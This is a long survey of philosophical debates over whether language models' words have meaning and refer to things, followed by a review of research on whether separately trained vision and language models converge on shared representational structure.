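Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts these theories into five positions. Models may have no semantics at all, or only conceptual role, which he calls "inferential semantics". They may refer to things because their internal structure matches the world's, or because they belong to chains of human word use. The fifth position is that only chatbots refer, because people's feedback has shaped them. Søgaard himself holds a sixth position, that internal structure and outside connections both contribute. Structure may fix what colour words refer to, and chains of use may fix what names refer to.

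### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a model trained only on text learns no meaning at all. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen land, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages so well that it can eventually cut the cable and answer in place of one islander.

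The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, and the octopus has no idea what to build. Later she says a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected any of these words with things in the world.

The octopus thought experiment's prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. Today's models give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, partly because they were trained on much more than two people's chat, including survival guides. The claim about meaning is harder to dismiss, because the octopus would not recognise a coconut lowered into the water as the thing the islanders had been writing about.

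William Merrill and colleagues formalised the problem in 2021. Their learner can't observe the world, but it can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as someone reading a computer program can learn from an "assert" statement that two things are equal. The learner emulates meaning if it can represent every expression in a way that lets it decide whether any two mean the same thing. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise the result in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, emulation is possible for languages with a strong form of transparency, but it can become uncomputable once an expression's value varies with its context.

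If every expression has the same value everywhere, the learner can go through all expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, and represent each one by the first expression that equals it. In arithmetic, it would represent both "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" as "5". If values depend on context, two expressions may agree in every context the learner has checked and differ in the next, and for some languages no finite amount of checking can rule this out.

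English is not transparent in this sense, because the meanings of words like "I", "here" and "tall" depend on context. But the negative result concerns exact emulation in the worst case, and a model may do well without it. The positive result is also limited, because emulation in this sense recovers which expressions share a meaning but not what they are about. If "5" stood for nine and every other numeral and sum shifted to match, all the equalities would still hold.

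### Meaning that consists in relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, but don't show, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine is possible, and can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live. People also know what a postage stamp is without having considered stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house or the scented stamps that intelligent ants might use. These stamps share a role: a sender pays for one and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

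On this view, a model that relates "stamp" correctly to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" has acquired part of the word's meaning. Finding out whether a model has done so requires studying its internal states, because its training objective and architecture can't settle the question. Piantadosi and Hill think text is good evidence of these relations between concepts because the human thought that produced the text uses them. They compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

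Søgaard finds it odd to deny that models learn how words relate to one another. Their training data is too large to memorise, so they have to predict missing words, and to do that well they must learn, for instance, that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He suspects that most people who say models have no semantics really mean that the models' words don't refer to anything.

A word's conceptual role does not determine what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relationships lets one determine a word's referent, but the permutation argument shows that relations among words alone can't do this. Another of Putnam's examples shows the same problem without formal logic. A city dweller may know of elms and beeches only that both are large trees that lose their leaves. The two words have nearly the same role in her thinking but refer to different trees.

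Piantadosi and Hill can accept some of this, because they treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They also grant that the octopus lacks the parts of "coconut" that involve how coconuts look. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both agree that a text-only model lacks something, but they differ on whether what it has counts as meaning.

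### Colours and places recovered from text

A more ambitious view is that the relations a model learns are rich enough to match those among things in the world, and that this match is what makes its words refer. Colour is a good test because text-only models have never seen any colours. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues placed 330 colour chips that English speakers had named in a colour space where distance approximates how different two colours look to people. They compared the distances between colours with the similarities between the vectors that language models compute for colour words. The two patterns corresponded significantly better than chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones.

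People learn about appearances from language in a similarly uneven way. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about what animals look like, but differ in their knowledge of the animals' colours.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran a comparable test for geography in 2023, using Llama 2, a family of open language models from Meta. They fed the models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the vectors for some of the places, then tested it on the rest. For the largest model, the formula explained about 91% of the variation in the test places' coordinates.

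In a control in the same study, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out when fitting the formula, and it did worse. It tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right location. They took this as a sign that the arrangement of places came from the model, whereas the formula had partly memorised the conversion into human coordinates. The researchers tied the model's internal map to the globe by supplying labelled places.

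#### Matching without labels

Matching words to pictures does not always require labels. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched the vectors of a language model and a vision model without giving the program any word-picture pairs. The program looked for the assignment that made the similarities among words best fit the similarities among pictures. In a trial with ten classes, it could check all 3,628,800 assignments, and it found up to 100% of the correct matches. An image classifier built this way was right 51.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

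Knowing what a few words refer to makes it much easier to work out what other words refer to. Aho and colleagues gave a program about 21 words already paired with pictures, then had it match two new words to two new pictures using only how similar the new items were to the known ones. It chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 83 known words, it chose correctly about 90% of the time.

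Søgaard argues that such matching works because words that people use together tend to refer to things that occur together. Someone describing a hike, for example, will mention mountains, trails and camping. Ramidi and Scharp build a theory of reference on this. In their account, patterns in the world cause patterns in human experience, which cause patterns in text and pictures. They suggest that a model's words need only have the right patterns, caused in the right way, to refer. If the octopus had a camera, they argue, it could compute vectors for its own pictures, search for the transformation that best fits them to the islanders' words, and work out what a coconut looks like before seeing one.

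This partly answers the permutation argument. Swapped interpretations keep every sentence true only because they reinterpret the predicates too. The matching program holds one relation constant, similarity of appearance, and searches for an assignment of words to pictures that preserves it. Ann and Bob are interchangeable if all we know is that they differ from each other, but cats, dogs, ships and trucks are not, because cats look more like dogs than like ships.

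But the researchers chose to compare similarity of appearance. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued, against a theory of Bertrand Russell's, that any collection with enough members has *some* relations that fit a given structure, so a match is trivial unless something picks out the relations that matter. Søgaard replies that cosine similarity is fixed in advance as the measure, and that the model's relations correspond to ones people recognise. Cosine similarities are weak support for this reply because the prediction loss doesn't determine them, although training seems to constrain them more than the loss alone does. The reply also addresses only the relations in the model, while Newman's objection applies to the relations in the world as well.

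Søgaard takes a better defence from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a correspondence gives a system's states content only if the system uses it and it explains why the system succeeds. Several studies have found that models perform better at language tasks the more closely their structure matches that of knowledge bases or of models for other languages. This is the right kind of evidence, but a correlation across models doesn't show that the match causes the success.

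The view that matching is enough faces two remaining problems. First, a picture vector is also a representation, so matching words to pictures only connects one set of representations to another. Søgaard accepts this and claims only "weak" reference, to the world as other representations present it. Ramidi and Scharp raise the second problem themselves, while arguing that shared structure need not reveal the deepest level of reality. "Dragon" has the same neighbours (serpents and monsters) in English, in Portuguese and among pictures, but dragons don't exist. How well each word fits the shared structure therefore can't explain the difference between "dragon" and "crocodile", which must lie in what caused people to write about them.

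### Reference inherited from other speakers

Many philosophers already accepted a causal theory of names. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name refers through a chain of speakers that leads back to an original naming, whatever the latest speaker believes. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein by that name, so the belief is a false one about Einstein rather than a true one about someone else. The city dweller's "elm" likewise refers to elms because her community includes people who can identify them.

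Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in a language model's input have natural histories of use in which they refer to things, so the input is more than bare strings. If reference depends on such histories and not on what a speaker has perceived, as when people today refer to Napoleon, the model's isolation from the world matters much less than Bender and Koller thought.

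Kripke's account of names is hard to apply to language models because it requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they got it from. If I call my pet aardvark "Napoleon", I'm not referring to the emperor, even though I learned the name from people who were. Mandelkern and Linzen left this difficulty open. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* argues that models don't need any intentions that they might be incapable of forming, and that their training itself preserves the link between a name and its bearer. The claim covers names and a much wider class that Koch calls paradigm terms. It doesn't depend on models having mental states, because it is about what the words refer to, not what a speaker has in mind. On this view, a model that learned the name "Kripke" from text about him would refer to him when it printed "Kripke was a philosopher",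 but a random letter generator that happened to print the same sentence would not.

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes training. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in works of philosophy uses the books as data, and what Kant meant doesn't affect the count. In the same way, the essay argues, training takes only word-sequence probabilities from people's posts, so it isn't part of a chain of communication.

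The essay argues instead that words refer to things because of what a system's designers intended. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees states a truth because people built it to state the temperature. A bank's automated message to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer, although nobody at the bank is thinking of him, because the bank set up its system to do that. Designers built ChatGPT to give true answers, and when it works as intended, the names it uses refer to things. A physically identical system that came about by accident would produce the same sentences but state no truths.

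This is plausible for chatbots, but it explains particular names less well. A model can mention a village that none of its designers has heard of, and their general wish for true answers picks out that village only because the model uses the name as the people who wrote about the village did. This explanation is close to Koch's own premise. The counting analogy is also too harsh, because a model's use of "Kripke" depends on what people wrote about Kripke, while a count of "and" discards everything about who or what a book discusses. Part of the essay's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence for either side.

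#### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think any account of how words refer to things must include the speaker's intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they understand her to mean that kind of bat. What she said still seems false, because her intention determined which kind she was talking about.

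Hattiangadi and Schoubye give many examples of ambiguity. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "There is something in the boot" may concern a shoe or a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English. They argue that the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so speakers' intentions must determine which conventions apply. A model has no such intentions, they conclude, so its sentences have no meaning of their own.

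Their examples are more damaging to Koch's account for ambiguous words than for names with only one bearer. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, the history of "bat" leads back to both animals and sports equipment. One could answer that the model's internal state determines which is meant, so if the state behind "bat" leads the model to write next about wings, the word refers to the animal. Piantadosi and Hill regard the conversion of internal states into language as one kind of intention, since the words come from a state that already plays the relevant role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the attitudes an intention requires, so the dispute becomes one about what an intention is.

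Their general argument also raises a question about people. If marks have infinitely many possible interpretations, so do brain states, and something has to give Sita's intention its content. Putnam's argument applies to thoughts as much as to words. Intentions can explain how a speaker chooses among meanings that her thoughts already have, but they can't be the ultimate source of meaning.

Søgaard objects that causal chains make reference too easy to achieve. Two models might both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", one because it has learned that people slam doors and the other because it has learned that "Benny" goes with "door". Both have the same causal connection to the text, as does a model that has learned only that full stops precede capital letters. Søgaard says that surely these models don't all understand English. He is right, but Koch's claim is about reference, not understanding.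 A parrot trained to say "Paris" may well produce a word that names Paris. Limiting the claim to reference makes the externalist position easier to defend, but less interesting to anyone who wants to know what goes on inside the model.

### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about things independently of anyone's interpretation. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" that writers on the subject often conflate.

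| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements that involve dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open how the second gets its meaning. Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in sensory detectors has this problem, because a sensory state that grounds the word "dog" must itself be connected to dogs. Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in the inferences they permit.

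*The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from theories of how brain states come to represent things. A state has to carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. It also needs a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. A causal connection is not enough on its own, because every effect carries information about its cause and this leaves no room for error. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges sometimes fire when there is no edge, and we can call this a mistake only because evolution selected the cells for detecting edges.

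A text-only model can meet the causal condition indirectly. The world affects people, people write, and their writing shapes the model. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long causal chains, though they don't learn about everything this way. The strongest case for selection is the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. If developers reward accurate answers, internal states that help produce such answers persist because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, Mollo and Millière suggest that next-token prediction can be enough in narrow domains. The Othello network is an example, since its record of the board helps it predict legal moves and causally affects which moves it predicts.

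On this account, visual input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer to things. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training rewarded it for tracking what the images show.

Søgaard places this view among those that reserve reference for chatbots, which fits the fine-tuning argument better than the argument about board games. He objects that it treats identical machines differently. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that chatbot training leaves every parameter unchanged. Only the trained copy would then refer, and thousands of downloaded copies would differ in the same invisible way. He calls this absurd, but theories that base reference on history imply such results. A forged banknote can match a genuine one fibre for fibre and still not be money. The result would be more worrying if reference were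 meant to explain what a model can do, because the two copies can do exactly the same things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the similar point that anyone who uses reference to explain a model's success should ask whether the model could succeed equally well without it.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (written in 2026 for a journal issue dated 2023), Cojocariu objects to using selection to explain how a language model's states could refer to things. The theory's credibility comes from animal cases. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so over many generations the world selected the detectors. A language model's states, by contrast, persist because human raters approved of its sentences. Cojocariu argues that the model only borrows the raters' contact with the world. In his view, grounding begins with an organism's encounters, as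 when a child who already knows cats learns the word "cat", and text can't transmit those encounters.

The difference is real when raters judge by impression. If they reliably reward a common misconception, training selects for what they believe rather than what is true. The objection is weaker when the outcome is checked without anyone's opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote runs or crashes. It is weaker still for the robot-control models that Mollo and Millière now point to, which learn from images, movements and whether actions succeed. Cojocariu also claims that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from great skill with words. That may be true, but it also means that his view doesn't predict what a text-only model will get wrong.

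In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee questions an assumption that most of these accounts share, that reference links one word to one thing. We can't inspect other people's private associations with "Paris", so we judge that they are referring to the French city from what they do. They distinguish it from the one in Texas, accept corrections and continue the conversation sensibly. Rhee calls the set of descriptions, memories, inferences and habits of correction behind this behavior a referential profile. People built such profiles by living in the world and left traces of them in language. Training converts those traces into relations among a model's vectors.

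This fills a gap in the externalist accounts, which explain why "Paris" has its referents but not how a model selects one of them in a given sentence. It doesn't replace those accounts, because a profile consists largely of relations and the permutation argument therefore applies to it too. Rhee relies on the history of human practice to connect the profile to the world, and so claims only a derivative form of reference for models, without understanding.

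### Which changes reference would survive

The most useful disagreement between the theories is about what happens to a word's reference when a model's vectors change. If reference comes from a history of use, changing the vectors may hardly affect it.

| What fixes reference | After retraining from a new random start | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chain of human use | Same referents, if the texts come from the same community | Same, unless the new use breaks with the old one |
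| Designers' intentions | Same, if their purpose is the same | Same, unless a new developer has another purpose |
| Structure that matches the world | Same, if the relations form again | Same only as far as the relations survive |
| Selection for carrying information | Same, if training again rewards tracking the same things | May change if training rewards something else |

On a conceptual-role theory, rotating or stretching all of a model's vectors changes no meanings if the relations that matter for inference stay the same. But changing one relation affects many words. Piantadosi and Hill note that when credit cards became a form of payment, the meaning of "postage stamp" shifted slightly, because people could buy stamps with a card. They regard such changes as growth, as when people who learned that water is H₂O enriched a concept they already had. On this view, stability is a matter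 of degree, and a model's meanings could change considerably before it made sense to say that the model had lost them. For Bender and Koller, and for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a text-only model has no meanings of its own, so only its readers' interpretations can be stable.

Human language gives some reason to think that a word can keep its referent while the mental states behind it vary. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that others shared their own meaning. They could all still talk about penguins. Chains of use are not perfectly stable, though, and a word's reference can change when people's practice changes. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding.

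A language model that writes "penguin" can rely on the same practice. If further training moves its vector for the word, the word still names penguins, and readers can object when the model writes something odd about them. But the community supports only public words in this way. Nobody uses a vector from the middle of a network in conversation, so speakers can't correct it when it stops tracking what it used to.

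## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same relations among concepts

Two models that made exactly the same predictions would have to share most of the relations among their last-layer vectors. No two real models predict identically, so researchers have to measure whether a retrained model relates "salmon" to "trout" and "river" the way its predecessor or a rival company's model does. In 2024 a group at MIT proposed that models become more alike in this respect as they improve. Other groups reworked the evidence several times during 2026, and it now supports a narrower claim.

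### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective, and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the world to the things that cast them.

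They expected convergence for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models trained on many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, and so more likely to converge on it. Deep networks also tend towards simple fits to their data, which may keep a very large model from using its spare capacity on an unusual solution. Kumar and colleagues' skull networks each had only one picture to draw, so they lacked the pressure that comes from many tasks.

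Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and either one identifies the event. One learner sees only the pictures and another only the sentences. Both train their vectors to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, much as word2vec does, and the dot product of two vectors ends up equal to the PMI of the two observations plus a constant. Because pictures and sentences correspond one to one with events, any two pictures occur together as often as the two matching sentences, so the two PMI tables are identical. The two learners' vectors therefore have the same dot products, and so the same lengths and angles.

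Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, it takes the k items whose vectors are most similar in one model, does the same in the other model, and computes the share of neighbours that both lists contain. The score for two models is the average over all items. Here are some invented similarities to a salmon, from a vision model that sees photographs and a language model that reads their captions:

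| Item | Vision model | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trout | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| shark | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| bear | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| truck | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With k = 2, salmon's nearest neighbours are trout and shark in the vision model, and trout and bear in the language model (bears often appear in sentences about salmon). The models share one of the two neighbours, so the score for salmon is 0.5. The score would be the same if the vision model's value for trout were 0.75 instead of 0.9, because the measure ignores how near a neighbour is.

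This 0.5 is also what guessing would give on average, because two models that each picked two of the four other items at random would be expected to share one of their two picks. In general, the chance level for k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which did well on more visual tasks were also more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they measured how many of the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model matched the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model. The match was closer for language models that predicted text better, and when the captions were more detailed. But the highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether this is strong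 agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

### How size inflates similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. In a limited sample, any entry in one model correlates slightly with any entry in another by chance, and wider models have more of these chance correlations. This affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the values in two models' complete tables of similarities. The chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of width to sample size, while that of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

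The other cause is the number of layers in each model. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances for a match by coincidence, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing, so that each picture goes with some other picture's caption, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

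(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score s is below c. Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large ones score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so an apparent rise with size becomes a slight fall.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, on which models converge on neighbourhoods and not on an overall geometry. (A correlation of 0.45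 is a weaker trend, though, and not the absence of one.)

### What happens with more pictures

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are the closest 1% of the set, which may be a loose sense of "neighbour". In a set this small, two models can both place a photograph of a car closest to the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set in *Back into Plato's Cave* to see whether the agreement would last. With more cars in the set, the vision model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

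At k = 10, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When k was kept at 1% of the set, the overlap stayed roughly constant. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure, and that the neighbourhood agreement that remained after calibration was coarse too.

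The researchers also tested the prediction that language models would keep becoming more similar to vision models as they improved. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models among the 55 language models they checked didn't continue the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they used two older measures of language skill.

Short captions seem to explain only part of the gap. A model can't represent what its input leaves out, so Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement on the order of all pairwise distances was only 51–58% of the level that vision models reach with one another. The rest of the gap seems to come from how the models organise what they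 know.

### Relations and distances at two scales

Gröger and colleagues compared a measure based on nearest neighbours, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and uses distances. Their result could therefore be due to either difference between the measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by adding a global measure that ignores distances.

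Tree overlap uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. For n items, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that two models have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The correlation between the two scores was 0.968.

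You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp( −|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ )

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths, each rescaled by its own model's typical distance, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

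| Strictness | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test necessarily gives lower scores, so the fall alone proves little. The better evidence is that scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, at both scales. In terms of the subway map, models increasingly agree on which stations are connected, but agree much less on the lengths of the tracks.

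### Tests of different strength

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that much of this dispute comes from tests of different strength. They call their account the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, because some tests imply others while some pairs of tests are independent. For exact agreement, the main ones are:

| What two models must agree on | Where it appears in the dispute |
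| --- | --- |
| Every distance | The ideal learners of Huh and colleagues |
| Every distance, up to a common scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances | Implied by both tests above |
| The links of the spanning tree | You and colleagues |
| The nearest neighbours | Huh, Gröger, Koepke and their colleagues |

If two models pass a test in one of the first three rows, they also pass every test below it. The last two rows are independent, since two models can share all their neighbour lists and still have different trees. The Platonic hypothesis is about the kind of agreement tested at the top of the table, but the evidence for it comes from the weaker tests at the bottom.

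Shi and colleagues also reran much of the work and found problems with each of the 2026 arguments. Calibrating the best match over all layers can reverse a trend, because the threshold for CKA is set by the layers with the highest chance level. Along the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. When the layer was fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested. The method may therefore partly explain why the global trend disappeared, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

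They attribute the collapse on large sets at least partly to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. They agree with Koepke and colleagues about the data, and their explanation doesn't restore the case for fine-grained agreement between vision and language. They also point out that a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that two models' trees shared were of this kind, so most of the supposedly global agreement was local. The number of other shared links was usually above chance, but it hasn't been shown to rise with size.

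Even the trend in neighbour overlap, which had survived calibration, can depend on how one prepares the data. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing vectors. They found that with this step, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family of language models, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 at the middle layer. When the vectors were rescaled to unit length instead, both measures fell with size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92.

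Vision and language models differ in which things they represent as more alike, and rescaling their distances doesn't remove the difference. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves from one model's distances to the other's. If the models ordered all distances the same way and only stretched them differently, a curve that never falls could match them. Allowing any such curve explained almost nothing that a straight line didn't.

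### Agreement between models of text

Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between images and text. A developer who retrains a language model compares text with text, where agreement is much stronger. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged their set to millions of items, the overlap between models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families also ranked the captions within a single ImageNet class by similarity in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

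Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random starting point. As the number of items compared grew from 256 to 16,384, the overlap in nearest neighbours within these pairs hardly fell, while the overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. Nelson and colleagues had found similar geometry in only one pair of Pythia models, so Shi's result adds support for stability under retraining, at least for small models with the same architecture and data.

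#### Translation without a dictionary

If two models organise text similarly enough, the shapes of their two sets of vectors should be enough to match one set to the other, even without a sentence that both models have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this with a program called vec2vec. It works on text encoders, models that turn a whole passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Different encoders usually give the same sentence unrelated vectors.

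The program gets a million vectors from each encoder, with different texts used for each. A small network for each encoder converts its vectors into a common space, and another converts vectors from the common space back into that encoder's space. During training, further networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors they can't distinguish. With this training alone, the translator could give every sentence a realistic vector that belongs to another sentence. Other terms in the loss require that a vector stay the same when translated and then translated back, and that the similarities within a batch of texts stay the same after translation. In a test on one pair of encoders, removing either requirement reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to about zero.

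Jha and colleagues scored each translated vector by checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidate vectors from the target encoder came from the same text (top-1 accuracy). One baseline left the vectors unchanged. The other used optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of vectors so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and had the advantage of seeing all the candidates.

| Encoders | Method | Cosine to true vector | Top-1 accuracy |
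| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite to GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% |
| | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% |
| | No translation | −0.03 | 0% |
| GTE to E5 | vec2vec | 0.87 | 99% |
| | Optimal transport | 0.84 | 100% |
| | No translation | 0.68 | 100% |

Optimal transport reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 without matching any text correctly, so a high cosine can be weak evidence of a good translation. GTE and E5 needed no translation because both are built on BERT, an older language model. The impressive results are for pairs built on different base models, such as Granite and GTR. Across all 20 translations in the main experiment, top-1 accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%.

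Accuracy was much less consistent in other tests. On medical records, which differ greatly from the questions and Wikipedia passages used in training, it ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of encoders. It was at most 35% when translating into CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. For one pair, accuracy fell to 1% when training used 10,000 vectors from one encoder instead of a million, but it was 81% with 50,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

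Jha and colleagues claim that, for models with the same objective and type of data, one can learn to translate between their vectors without any matched examples. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It matters for privacy because, for some pairs of encoders, they recovered some information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails from the translated vectors alone.

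#### A rotation is nearly enough

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) obtained equal or better results on most pairs of encoders with a linear map. The program sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters across encoders that best preserves the similarities among them. It repeats this 30 times to reduce errors. It then uses each text's position relative to the matched clusters to find rough counterparts in the other encoder. From these it computes the best rotation (or reflection), applies it, finds better counterparts and repeats.

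With 60,000 sentences, 8,192 of them reserved for testing, this method reached 96–100% top-1 accuracy on every pair of encoders. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair required 30 clusters instead of 20 and still failed occasionally, with accuracy falling to about 90%.

This result is evidence about geometry as well as relations. A rotation preserves every angle, so if a map close to a rotation brings one encoder's vectors near enough to the other's to pick out the right sentence, the angles between vectors must be fairly similar in the two encoders. The match is not exact, because after Dar subtracted the average vector from each set, the cosine between translated and true vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71.

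Both programs are stronger evidence about text encoders than about the inner layers of a chatbot. Developers train encoders to place similar passages close together, so some of the geometry that these programs use is a deliberate result of training. The translations, like the matching of words to pictures, don't establish what either set of vectors refers to.

### What agreement is evidence of

Models could agree because the world has a structure that they all learn, or because people built and tested them in similar ways. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain the agreement, because a representation also depends on the input. Even an untrained network tends to put two nearly identical photographs close together.

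Shared training methods can also make models more similar. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. With plain gradient descent, no pair of runs met their standard for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they used. With weight decay or very small starting weights, runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Several of their predictions failed in larger networks, including the prediction that networks trained without weight decay would disagree on neighbours. Still, if developers use the same penalties and architectures, some of the similarity between their models may come from these shared choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that resemble people and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

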